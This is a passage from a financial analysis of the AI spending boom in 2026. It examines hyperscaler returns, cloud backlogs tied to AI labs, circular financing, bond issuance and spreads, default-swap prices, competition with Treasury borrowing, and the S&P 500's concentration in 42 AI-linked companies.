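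AWS's published results allow a rough estimate of the return. Its operating profit was $6.3 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $25 billion annualized. Amazon spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2025, judging by the cash-flow figures in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). If that spending produced all the extra profit, it earned about 22% a year before tax. The true figure could be higher, because some of the $116 billion went to warehouses, or lower, because AWS would have grown somewhat without AI.

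Amazon will find this harder to repeat because it spent $211 billion in the following twelve months. Chief executive Andy Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. At 40% growth and today's profit margin, AWS would add about $28 billion of yearly profit, or 13% of that spending. That would still be a decent return, but much lower than 22%, and it requires AWS to meet an ambitious forecast.

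Other uses of AI are further from being profitable. Meta doesn't run a large cloud business and earns its return mostly through better-targeted advertising. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors its AI model, Muse, was very expensive to run and would become profitable only after computing costs fell sharply, which it expected within a year.

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, Amazon's dropped about 7% in late trading and Microsoft's rose about 4%. Microsoft was the only one of the three with positive free cash flow that quarter. But Alphabet and Amazon had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, so the price moves can't show how much investors cared about free cash flow.

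### Backlogs and the AI labs

A cloud company's backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. Gupta and Roberts put the total near $1.7 trillion in August. Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026) reports that AWS's backlog rose from $496 billion in the second quarter to $578 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure equals about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, and Google Cloud's was $514 billion in the second quarter.

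A backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast because customers have signed contracts. But its value depends on their ability to pay, and some of the largest customers are AI labs that spend more than they earn. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and in January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI made up about 45% of its backlog, which was then $625 billion. The OpenAI contract can explain most of the 73% increase. Between the end of December and the end of September the backlog grew by only 8%.

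Oracle depends on OpenAI even more. OpenAI promised it $60 billion a year for data centres that Oracle hadn't yet built, and Cembalest pointed out that OpenAI didn't yet earn that much. Amazon and Google have large contracts with Anthropic, but they don't regularly publish what share of their backlogs comes from the labs.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI had spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion and yearly revenue of $10 billion to $20 billion. Cembalest called the company arguably the biggest single-company risk to "the whole AI story". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the commitments would run over about eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI forecast revenue of $90 billion for 2027, having raised that forecast by half in three months. Unless its revenue grows far beyond that, it will need investors to pay a large part of its bills or suppliers to renegotiate.

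If a lab couldn't pay, a cloud company could rent the capacity to someone else. When demand exceeds supply, as in October 2026, the cloud company might lose little. But a lab is most likely to run out of money when investors have lost confidence in AI, and other customers would probably be cutting back then too.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. All three sell computing to the labs they have invested in. Nvidia has also invested in companies that use its chips. The money a supplier invests can therefore come back to it as sales.

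Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on that company's cloud. At Google Cloud's operating margin of 36%, the cloud company reports $3.6 billion of profit, even though no outside customer has paid it anything. Its free cash flow also improves, because the lab's payments count as operating cash flow, while buying shares in the lab doesn't count as capital expenditure. If new investors later value the stake at $30 billion, the cloud company can also report a $20 billion gain.

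In practice the labs have many paying customers and other investors, so only part of their spending is circular in this way. Nvidia defended itself in a November 2025 note to analysts, which Cembalest summarises. It had invested $4.7 billion in private companies that year, equal to 3% of its revenue, and said these companies raised most of their money elsewhere. Its customers took 53 days on average to pay, so it wasn't giving them long credit. This is a fair answer to the claim that Nvidia was funding its own sales in 2025, but it doesn't address the resale guarantees that chip designers give to lenders, or the cloud companies, whose stakes in the labs are much larger.

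Gains on these stakes have made the underlying business look more profitable than it is. In the first quarter of 2026, profits rose 26% at the S&P 500 companies that had reported by early May. According to *Abandon Ship!* (Cembalest, 2026), the rise would have been closer to 16% without the increased value of Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic, and the median company's earnings per share grew by 10%. Cembalest wrote in September that gains on Anthropic and OpenAI still made up an unusually large share of the index's earnings.

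The gains can also reverse. Alphabet made $99 billion on its shareholdings, including those in SpaceX and Anthropic, in the second quarter and lost $8.7 billion on them in the third, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Amazon's net income fell by 2.4% in the third quarter despite good results, mainly because the year-earlier figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

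This objection is stronger against share prices than against JPMorgan's argument about the hyperscalers. The $900 billion forecast is for operating cash flow, which excludes gains on shares. It does include the labs' payments for computing, so part of it depends on investors continuing to fund the labs.

### The $650 billion a year

JPMorgan's credit strategists estimated in a November 2025 note that the whole build-out could require $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), by a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, cites the note and confirms the figure that the press reported. *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns* equates this to about 0.58% of the world's economic output, or $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. The iPhone comparison implies about 1.56 billion users, close to the 1.5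 billion given in OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*.

The estimate seems to assume that the revenue continues indefinitely. A 10% return on the $5.1 trillion JPMorgan then expected companies to spend is $510 billion a year, so revenue of $650 billion would leave $140 billion for electricity, staff, repairs and new chips. That isn't enough to keep the data centres running for long, because replacing the chips alone would cost several times as much.

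A more cautious method treats the cost of each asset like a mortgage, repaid with 10% interest in equal yearly payments before the asset wears out. If 55% of the $5.1 trillion goes on chips, in line with JPMorgan's forecast, that is $2.8 trillion to repay over six years. The other $2.3 trillion pays for buildings and power, which might last 30 years. The yearly payments are about $640 billion for the chips and $240 billion for the rest, nearly $890 billion in total, before electricity and staff. If the chips last only three years, the total rises to almost $1.4 trillion. The $650 billion is therefore best read as a minimum. It was also based on the earlier spending forecast, and scaling it up to $5.5 trillion gives about $700 billion.

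Comparing this with current AI revenue is difficult because most hyperscalers don't report AI revenue separately. In January, Cembalest could find only one that did, Microsoft. Adding up companies' figures also counts some money twice, since OpenAI's customers pay OpenAI, which then pays Microsoft.

Cloud revenue sets an upper limit on much of the revenue from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud were bringing in about $440 billion a year from AI and everything else, about $157 billion more than a year earlier. Even if all the new revenue came from AI, it was less than a quarter of what JPMorgan said the build-out would need. Smaller cloud companies, AI subscriptions and better advertising add to the total. But by the end of 2026 companies will have spent only about an eighth of the $5.5 trillion, and what the rest pays for can't earn anything until it is built.

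If the three cloud businesses keep growing at 40% a year, they will add $650 billion in annual revenue by about mid-2029 and $890 billion by early 2030. AWS, the largest, has forecast that kind of growth only through 2028.

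## Whether credit markets are holding

Until that revenue arrives, the build-out depends on lenders. According to Estrada's June summary, JPMorgan's mid-year outlook argued that the debt markets were holding. That can mean that borrowers can sell all the bonds they offer, that they can do so without paying much more than before, that other borrowers can still raise money, or that borrowers keep up their payments.

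Analysts measure demand for the bonds by comparing investors' orders with the amount on offer, and the compensation investors require for risk by the credit spread. To see whether this borrowing is crowding out other companies and governments, they look at how much those borrowers raise and at what yield. Defaults usually take years to appear, so analysts watch the price of insurance against default as well as defaults themselves.

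Between June and early December 2026, AI borrowers had to pay noticeably higher yields, but the largest of them still found plenty of buyers for their debt. A company can keep building if buyers want more yield, though its borrowing becomes more expensive. If it runs out of buyers, it has to stop building or find cash elsewhere.

### Orders for the bonds

When a large company sells bonds, its banks suggest a spread, collect orders and usually lower the spread if orders are plentiful. Nvidia sold bonds on 15 June for the first time in five years, in seven parts maturing in two to 30 years, according to the news site Coinlive. Investors ordered about $85 billion, 3.4 times the $25 billion on offer. They had plenty of alternatives. Hamid's team had counted more than $300 billion of AI-linked bonds worldwide since November 2025.

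Nvidia's ratio of orders to bonds offered was roughly normal for the time. Jackson and Liu estimate that the hyperscalers' US bond sales in the first half of 2026 drew orders averaging 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount offered. But the first surprise sale by a hyperscaler in the second half drew only 1.4 times. That sale would have fallen short if investors had withdrawn 30% of their orders, while Nvidia could have lost 70% and still sold all its bonds.

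Order totals can overstate demand because investors often request more bonds than they want, expecting to receive only part of their order. The totals can also understate demand when a sale comes without warning and investors have no cash ready. MUFG (2026), a Japanese bank, lists unexpected timing among the causes of that summer's weakness in technology bonds.

The ratio rose in November, when Meta offered $15 billion of dollar bonds and drew orders of up to $58 billion, or 3.9 times the amount offered, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). A day later it sold €9 billion of bonds in Europe. Orders reached €53 billion, a record for a European corporate bond, according to 정's *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (2026). The brewer AB InBev set the previous record of €31 billion in 2016.

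### The June forecasts for 2026

Matt Brill, who runs North American high-grade investing at the fund manager Invesco, provides the best check on JPMorgan's June forecast for hyperscaler bonds. His *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) breaks down the year's sales by company and currency as of 30 November. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold $158 billion of bonds in dollars and about $71 billion in other currencies, and Microsoft had sold none.

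Brill's $25 billion for Meta equals its April sale alone, so it seems to leave out the November bonds. Adding them gives these totals:

| Hyperscaler bonds, 2026 | June forecast | Sold by end of November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | $150bn | $173bn | +15% |
| In other currencies | $100bn | about $81bn | –19% |
| Total | $250bn | about $254bn | +2% |

The forecast for the total was almost exactly right, although most of the year's sales had already happened when JPMorgan made it. Jackson and Liu counted $194 billion by the end of June, more than three quarters of the forecast. (Their count must include foreign currencies or project bonds, because Brill's dollar total was smaller than that five months later.)

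Other published totals are much higher or lower, mostly because they count different things. Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* cites a low count from the fund manager Vanguard that probably covers only dollar bonds. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) cites a high count from Goldman Sachs that includes loans and smaller companies. Japan Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reports the broadest forecast.

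| Source | What it counts | Period in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Five hyperscalers' debt | To July | $132bn |
| Jackson and Liu | Five hyperscalers' bonds | To June | $194bn |
| Cembalest | Five hyperscalers and Nvidia, with SPVs they support | To August | about $320bn |
| JPMorgan credit strategists | High-grade AI bonds | Full year, estimated in November | $368bn |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related bonds and loans worldwide | To about late July | $489bn |
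| Morgan Stanley | All AI-related debt worldwide | Full year, forecast in June | over $570bn |

Even for 2025, a completed year, totals for the same five companies range from $93 billion (Vanguard) to $121 billion (a post on the Oxford Law Blogs), with Jackson and Liu at $109 billion. A growth rate is therefore unreliable if its figures for the two years come from different sources.

The $368 billion covers more borrowers than JPMorgan's June forecast of $250 billion, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the forecast was far too low. The hyperscalers' $254 billion, Nvidia's $25 billion and the $85 billion of data-centre project bonds that the bank expected in August add up to $364 billion. That is close enough to suggest that the $368 billion includes all three, though the match could be a coincidence.

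JPMorgan also expected about $170 billion from data-centre and chip companies outside the core high-grade market. This forecast is hard to check because no later count covers exactly the same category. The bank did underestimate high-grade bond sales by technology companies other than the hyperscalers, and in August it raised that forecast from $78 billion to $146 billion, 金融界 reports. Nvidia and SpaceX, which each sold $25 billion of bonds in June, could account for $50 billion of the $68 billion increase.

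In November 2025, JPMorgan's strategists expected technology, media and telecoms companies to borrow about $400 billion in the high-grade bond market in 2026, according to Treasury & Risk's *JPMorgan Expects AI Boom to Drive Record Bond Sales Next Year* (2025). They later raised the forecast to $450 billion and, in August 2026, to $540 billion.

### The price lenders charge

Technology companies used to pay less to borrow than the average high-grade company, because most of them had little debt. MUFG put the average spread on their dollar bonds at 83 basis points as of 17 July 2026, compared with 76 for the whole high-grade index. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is AI-related debt an issuer problem or a concern for broader credit* gives a wider spread for the sector in late 2025, 88 basis points, up from 69 that August.

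The averages hide large differences between companies. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that is also building AI data centres, sold its first bonds on 23 June. By mid-July its spreads had risen at every maturity, and by most on the longest bonds:

| SpaceX bond | Spread at sale | Spread on 17 July | Approximate loss to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year | 110bp | 142bp | 1.4% |
| 10-year | 140bp | 192bp | 4% |
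| 30-year | 175bp | 238bp | 8% |

The losses are estimates that assume Treasury yields stayed the same. A long bond loses more because its buyer earns the old, lower yield for longer.

Amazon's summer bonds also traded weakly. After investors absorbed about $75 billion of extra supply in June and July, spreads on some hyperscalers' bonds widened by about 15 basis points, then partly recovered in early August. According to 东方财富网, JPMorgan had expected in June that the largest companies' profits would keep investors calm as bond sales grew. Investors kept buying, but they were less calm than JPMorgan expected.

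Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026) argued on 3 August that this was mainly a problem at Oracle. The other four hyperscalers' spreads had been at or below the average for AA-rated companies since the start of 2025. That was a fair objection to claims that lenders were abandoning the whole group. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* points out that Oracle and SpaceX were the only big AI borrowers rated BBB. They pulled up the average spread for technology companies.

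Meta's November sale makes the Oracle explanation harder to accept. Its longest dollar bond, due in 2056, paid 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries, almost 0.9 points more than the bond it sold in April. Although Meta is rated AA-, it paid a wider spread on 30-year debt than SpaceX had in June. In euros, it paid 1.4 times what Alphabet did (Ehsan 2026, *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*).

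Demand was about equally strong in Meta's two dollar bond sales, but investors wanted much more yield in April than in November. In April they ordered up to $96 billion of bonds when Meta offered $25 billion. That is 3.8 times the amount offered, almost the same ratio as in November.

Analysts disagree about the reason. Erica Spear, a credit strategist at JPMorgan, thought investors were worried more about how many bonds were still to come than about whether the companies could repay them. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thought they were reassessing the companies themselves. In *The Market Is Asking Questions* (July 2026), he asked whether AI would earn enough before the chips and buildings lost their value. In September he pointed out that the cost of insuring hyperscaler debt had risen, while the cost of insuring the debt of banks, the largest group of bond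 issuers, had not.

Slok's comparison with banks rules out a general fear of corporate debt, but it can't separate Slok's explanation from Spear's, because the hyperscalers' borrowing had also grown fastest. Their free cash flow can't separate the two either, because when it falls, a company becomes a little riskier and also has to sell more bonds. S&P changed the outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative because AI spending was reducing its cash flow, which suggests that both explanations apply.

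Higher spreads do little to discourage the hyperscalers from borrowing. Meta planned to invest up to $145 billion in 2026. An extra 0.9 points on all $15 billion of its dollar bonds would cost $135 million a year, about 0.1% of that amount. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer that a company expecting returns of 30% to 50% on AI may not care if spreads rise by another half point or full point. If so, investors can't rely on higher spreads to slow the supply of bonds and have a reason to wait for better terms. Brill writes that Invesco is holding money back for this purpose.

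### How much more lenders could buy

In early August JPMorgan responded to these worries by estimating that the hyperscalers could sell about $1.7 trillion more high-grade bonds before investors became concerned about holding too much of their debt. *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* quotes the bank's report as saying that the summer's wider spreads were "not a reflection of insurers already hitting issuer risk limits".

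Investors limit how much of one company's debt they hold because a single default can badly damage a concentrated portfolio. An insurer, for example, might let no borrower make up more than 3% of its bonds. An analyst can estimate how many more bonds a company could sell by assuming that investors hold each company's bonds in proportion to its share of the market, then calculating how much the company could issue before its share reached the limit.

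The hyperscalers are well below that point. In September six of them made up about 5% of the US high-grade index, twice their share two years earlier, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元 小摩：债市有能力消化发债潮、科技巨头仍可加杠杆* (2026). Suppose the market is worth $10 trillion, so that the six have $500 billion of bonds outstanding, and only their own borrowing adds to it:

| Limit per company | Combined share at the limit | Room for new bonds |
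|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | $0.8tn |
| 3% | 18% | $1.6tn |
| 4% | 24% | $2.5tn |

A 3% limit gives a result close to JPMorgan's, though the bank may have calculated it differently. The result depends heavily on the limit, which varies between investors. The method also assumes that every company borrows up to its limit. Microsoft has not sold bonds since 2017, and if that continues, investors can't simply transfer its share to Oracle.

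Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management reached a similar figure in September by looking at the borrowers. She said six hyperscalers could add about $1.5 trillion of debt without obvious strain on their finances. If their EBITDA were $880 billion, borrowing that much would raise their net debt from 0.9 times EBITDA to the high-grade average of 2.6. That EBITDA is plausible for companies with about $750 billion of operating cash flow, but a company with net debt of 2.6 times EBITDA would be unlikely to keep an AA rating.

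The two estimates measure different limits, so their closeness doesn't confirm either one. The first depends on how much investors will hold of one company's debt, and the second on how much debt the companies can support. Neither includes a price, so investors could have room for another $1.7 trillion and still refuse to buy it at the spreads of early 2026.

Brill's figures suggest that the hyperscalers' finances have not deteriorated much so far. Their debts grew by $365 billion between the end of 2024 and November 2026, while their yearly EBITDA grew by $323 billion, and the ratio of debt to EBITDA changed little.

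The borrowing JPMorgan forecasts would use most of the market's estimated capacity. Its June funding plan called for $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds through 2030, or about $1.7 trillion after subtracting the $368 billion for 2026. The August estimate of capacity was also $1.7 trillion. Developers and chip companies will issue some of those bonds, and the market will probably grow, so the hyperscalers should stay under the limit. Jackson and Liu expected them to approach 10% of the market by 2030.

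### Competition with other companies

Heavy borrowing by AI companies could crowd out other borrowers by using up investors' money. Other companies would then sell fewer bonds or pay wider spreads.

Companies other than the hyperscalers and Nvidia sold more bonds in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of mergers. Brill cites figures from SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, which show that US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in those months, an increase of almost 30%, or about $435 billion. Cembalest's count for the hyperscalers and Nvidia over the same period was $320 billion. So even if those six companies had sold no bonds in early 2025, sales by all other companies would still have risen by over $100 billion.

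Spreads across the whole high-grade market show little harm either, averaging 76 basis points in July and in the high 70s at the end of November. Queen called this "a tale of two markets", with wide spreads for the hyperscalers and historically narrow ones for most other companies. Some bonds from borrowers rated AA or A traded like BBB or even junk bonds.

Borrowing was relatively expensive even though spreads were narrow, because Treasury yields were high. High-grade yields were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade. Insurers and pension funds often care more about total yield than the spread, which helps explain why they kept buying bonds.

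Morgan Stanley's *Record corporate debt issuance of $1.4 trillion so far this year* (2026) was more cautious. It found strong demand at mid-year, supported by record flows into credit funds, but described the balance between supply and demand as increasingly fragile. Investors can pull money out of those funds much faster than companies can cancel data centres.

### Competition with the US Treasury

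Hyperscalers and the US government both sell many bonds that mature in 20 to 40 years, and the same pension funds and insurers buy them. In September Cembalest compared the two borrowers' bonds by converting them into ten-year equivalents, which adjust for how strongly a bond's price reacts to interest rates. At a yield of 5%, a 30-year bond reacts about twice as strongly as a ten-year bond, so $10 billion of 30-year bonds counts as roughly $20 billion of ten-year bonds.

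The current text of Cembalest's 1 September paper puts long-dated debt from the hyperscalers and Nvidia at $310 billion in ten-year equivalents, or 50% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing in 2026. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) attributes different figures to him, $303 billion and 68%.

| Version | AI companies' long-term debt | Share of Treasury borrowing | Implied Treasury borrowing |
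|---|---|---|---|
| Cembalest's paper | $310bn | 50% | $620bn |
| Tiarsmith's article | $303bn | 68% | about $446bn |

The companies' debt is almost the same in both, so nearly all of the difference comes from the estimate of government borrowing. Cembalest may have changed which Treasuries he counted or how he subtracted those that matured. The 50% figure is probably the corrected one, even though Tiarsmith's article, which gives 68%, came out on 10 September. The chart behind the 50% cites data from 2 September, a day after the date on the paper, which suggests that Cembalest revised the paper after publication.

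The companies were adding enough long-term debt to matter to the government. If investors have a fixed amount to put into long bonds, the Treasury has to offer a higher yield to sell its own. Yields rose in 2026. Patterson and Mallaby noted in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that by August yields were approaching levels last seen before the 2008 financial crisis.

It is much less clear how much of the rise came from AI. Cembalest named strong economic growth and government deficits as other causes, and wrote only that the hyperscalers "may be causing" an imbalance in long-term bonds. Investors also worried about inflation and expected central banks to raise rates. Aliaga thought the fear that there would be too few buyers was exaggerated.

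On 19 August the Treasury tried to push long-term yields down by announcing that it would buy back at least $11 billion of 10- to 30-year Treasuries a month, up from $5 billion, and pay for them with shorter-term debt or cash. If the extra $6 billion has an average maturity of 20 years, it removes about $10 billion of ten-year equivalents a month. The extra purchases would then offset about a quarter of the almost $40 billion a month that the hyperscalers and Nvidia had been adding through their borrowing.

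At the start of September, the ten-year yield was slightly higher than when the Treasury made the announcement. This may mean that moderate changes in supply have little effect on yields, which would also weaken the case against the hyperscalers. But two weeks is a short test, and other news could have pushed yields up.

### The price of default insurance

No hyperscaler had defaulted by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the debt is safe, since most of it was less than two years old and much of what it paid for was still under construction.

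Credit default swaps (CDS) give an earlier signal. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. On 17 July the fee for five years of protection was 189 basis points for Oracle, according to MUFG, and between 48 and 76 for the other four hyperscalers. The high-grade CDS index was at 51 basis points and the high-yield index at 306.

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a fee of 189 basis points a year implies roughly a 3% chance of default each year, or 15% over five years. At 57 basis points, the fee for two of the other companies, the five-year chance is under 5%.

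Oracle's real chances of default are probably lower than the price of its credit default swaps implies. Sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and investors also buy Oracle's swaps to protect themselves against a slump in AI generally, which raises the fee. Still, the fee had roughly quadrupled since September 2025, and on 9 July S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk.

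JPMorgan's analysts also differed on Oracle. Cembalest called its debt overpriced in September 2025, and its spreads then rose sharply. In August 2026, after the downgrade, Spear's team still recommended its bonds because they paid much more than other hyperscalers' bonds. The two views are compatible, since Oracle's bonds could have become good value once their spreads widened.

### The forecast for 2027

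In November, JPMorgan forecast $450 billion of high-grade AI bonds in 2027, 22% more than its figure for 2026. 中财网 also reports that the bank's strategists warned then that the debt markets were approaching capacity, which seems to conflict with its August estimate of $1.7 trillion of room. The most likely explanation is that the August figure was the total that investors could eventually hold, and the November warning was about how much they could take in a single year.

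Other forecasts for 2027 are lower but cover fewer bonds. Jackson and Liu expected the five hyperscalers to issue $220 billion to $300 billion. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, described a scenario in which hyperscalers and chip companies issue about $340 billion, not counting any separate financing for data centres or chips. JPMorgan's total is about $110 billion higher than Papai's. Data-centre projects could account for the difference, since JPMorgan said in August that they would easily raise more than $100 billion if most of those then planned went ahead.

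Papai called 2027 the real stress test for this market. Few of the hyperscalers' existing bonds mature soon, so investors will have to fund most of the $450 billion from interest income, new savings or the sale of other bonds. With banks, investors can often buy new bonds with the money repaid on old ones.

Brill expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. On that path, their need to borrow could begin to fall in 2028, which is consistent with JPMorgan's forecast that bond sales will level off. Lenders to data-centre projects are already seeking more protection through faster repayment, stronger leases and finished buildings instead of construction sites.

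Buyers are most likely to run out if fund flows reverse. Bond dealers, the banks that trade with investors, normally limit the effect of heavy selling by buying some of the bonds and holding them until other buyers appear. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* found that dealers had sold more corporate bonds than they owned, possibly because they had little room on their balance sheets. If large funds had to sell hyperscaler bonds while the companies were still issuing new ones, dealers might absorb little of the selling, and spreads could rise much further than they did in July.

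## Market concentration: the 42 AI companies

AI companies make up about half of the value of the S&P 500, so anyone who saves through a fund that tracks it has roughly half of that money in companies tied to AI, perhaps without meaning to. Six hyperscalers also make up about 5% of the American high-grade bond index.

Cembalest's best-known figure is higher. In January 2026 he calculated that 42 AI companies had accounted for 65% to 75% of the index's returns, profit growth and growth in capital spending since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Their share of total profits is much smaller.

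### Share of the growth and share of the total

A group of companies can account for a much larger share of an index's earnings growth than of its total earnings. If the index's earnings rise from 100 to 130 and the group's rise from 30 to 51, the group supplies 21 of the 30 points of growth, or 70%, but earns 51 of the 130, or 39%. A reader who confuses the two percentages will think the index depends on the group almost twice as much as it does.

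This mistake is easy to make from the cover of the January outlook, where Cembalest wrote that the 42 companies had generated 65% to 75% of "S&P 500 earnings, profits and capital spending". Earnings and profits are the same thing, and inside the outlook he replaced "earnings" with "returns". His table shows that all three figures are shares of the change since November 2022, and that "capital spending" includes research and development.

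The table also shows that the 42 companies' earnings grew by 153%, while those of the rest of the index grew by 19%. For the group to have supplied 66% of the growth, it must have started with about 19% of the index's earnings. If the index earned 100 at the start, the group's earnings rose from 19 to 49 and the others' from 81 to 96, so the group ended with 34% of the total.

| Measure | Growth, 42 AI companies | Growth, rest of the index | AI share of the growth | AI share of the total, Nov 2022 (inferred) | AI share of the total, Dec 2025 (inferred) |
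|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 190% | 26% | 78% | 33% | 53% |
| Earnings | 153% | 19% | 66% | 19% | 34% |
| Capex and R&D | 68% | 19% | 71% | 41% | 49% |

The inferred figures are rough, but the 53% share for all 42 companies is consistent with Cembalest's statement that 28 of them made up 50% of the index's value in December.

So the AI companies earned about a third of the index's profits, not two thirds, and made up about half of its value and investment. Their share of investment is still rising. Five hyperscalers alone accounted for 13% of the index's capital expenditure in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

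### How the figure changes with the dates

In May, Cembalest recalculated the 42 companies' share of the growth up to 30 April 2026 from four starting dates:

| Growth since | Share prices | Earnings | Capex and R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 76% | 87% | 75% |
| November 2023 | 68% | 105% | 83% |
| November 2024 | 81% | 99% | 88% |
| November 2025 | 42% | 193% | 84% |

A share above 100% means the other companies' combined earnings fell. Since November 2025, for every $100 that the index's earnings rose, the AI companies' earnings rose by $193 and the other companies' fell by $93. The median company still reported higher earnings than a year before, so the fall probably came from a few large companies or one-off charges.

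Measuring from November 2022 makes the AI companies' share price gains look larger, because the seven largest technology stocks had lost half their value that year and part of the later rise was a recovery. But the AI companies also supplied 68% of the price gains since November 2023 and 81% of those since November 2024, so the rebound doesn't explain most of their lead.

The earnings figure is less stable. Measured from the same starting date, it rose from 66% in the January outlook to 87% in May, partly because of gains on stakes in AI labs. The range Cembalest quotes also moved, from 65–75% in January to 75–85% in May and 65–80% in June.

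In *The Blob*, a September podcast, Cembalest (2025) gave an even higher figure for investment, saying that about 40 AI stocks had produced over 90% of the growth in capex and R&D. Three months later his figure was 71%. He had probably changed the way he counted, because the hyperscalers were spending faster than ever during those months. It seems safe to say that AI companies supplied most of the growth on all three measures, but not to rely on any one percentage.

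### Who is in the basket

Cembalest sorts the 42 companies into three groups. The 28 "direct AI" companies include all five hyperscalers, chip makers such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, and also Apple, Tesla, Uber, Adobe and Salesforce. Another eight are electricity companies, such as Constellation and Vistra. The remaining six, including Eaton and GE Vernova, make or install equipment such as transformers and cooling systems.

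The electricity and equipment companies hardly affect the result. Together they accounted for about 2 of the 78 percentage points for share prices and 3 of the 66 for earnings.

The breadth of the "direct" group matters much more. Apple earns most of its money from phones, Tesla from cars and Uber from rides, but all of their profit growth counts as AI growth. So does profit growth from Amazon's shops and Google's search advertising. Cembalest lists the companies without giving a cut-off, such as a minimum share of sales from AI. Profits from AI alone would be far lower, but the companies don't publish enough to calculate them.

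Hindsight could also inflate the figures. After any rally, an analyst can pick out a few dozen companies that supplied most of the gains, and it is easier to see a company as an AI company once its shares have soared. Palantir and Super Micro Computer joined the S&P 500 only in 2024, after large rises. But Cembalest did not choose only winners. He included Intel, whose earnings and market value had both fallen since November 2022 when he discussed it in September 2025.

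Cembalest was already using an earlier version of his list in September 2025, so the companies' results after that date are a fairer test. From November 2025 to April 2026 they supplied 42% of the index's price gains but made up about half of its value, so their shares rose more slowly than the rest. They also supplied 84% of the growth in investment and more than all of the growth in earnings. Choosing the companies in hindsight may have made their share-price record look better, but it can't explain their lead in earnings and investment growth.

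AI shares soon pulled ahead again. According to June figures relayed by Monchau, of the Swiss bank Syz, the S&P 500 was up 9.8% for the year but only 3.5% without AI-related stocks. If those stocks made up half of the index in January, they supplied about four fifths of its gain. In October, Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street* (2026) attributed two thirds of the index's rise since 2024 to 42 AI stocks.

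In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, market analyst Jim Bianco (2026) tracks 41 companies: 29 direct AI companies, eight utilities and four equipment makers. In October they made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's value. This confirms that the AI companies' share of the total is about half, well below their share of the growth. Bianco took the classification from Cembalest, so the figure doesn't test whether Cembalest chose the right companies.

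### Past booms and other countries

Bianco also used a chart by Michael Hartnett of Bank of America to compare the 49% with earlier periods when one group of shares dominated the market. Only nineteenth-century American railways reached a higher share. But Bianco replaced Hartnett's figure for the current boom with the figure for his own broader basket and left the earlier booms unchanged. A group of internet-era companies would also have peaked higher if it had included their electricity suppliers and equipment makers, so the ranking probably exaggerates how unusual 2026 is.

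Measures that use the same definition over time still show a very concentrated market. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* puts the information technology sector at 37% of the S&P 500, above its level in the late 1990s. The ten largest companies' share of the index has risen from 17% in 2015 to about 40% now. In *The Blob*, Cembalest noted that technology stocks supplied a large share of price gains in the 1990s, but a much smaller share of earnings growth and investment than they do today.

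The ten largest companies' 40% share of the American market is low by international standards. Cembalest charted the same share in several dozen national markets, and only Japan and India had a lower one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because small countries have few large companies and their indices are inevitably top-heavy. Few people outside those countries keep most of their savings there, whereas American shares make up about 64% of the main world index, according to Cambridge Associates, and ten American companies make up about a quarter of it. The top-ten share also doesn't measure how closely the companies are linked. A bank, a brewer and an oil company are unlikely to have a bad year for the same reason, but Nvidia's revenue comes largely from Microsoft, Amazon and other companies near the top of the same list.

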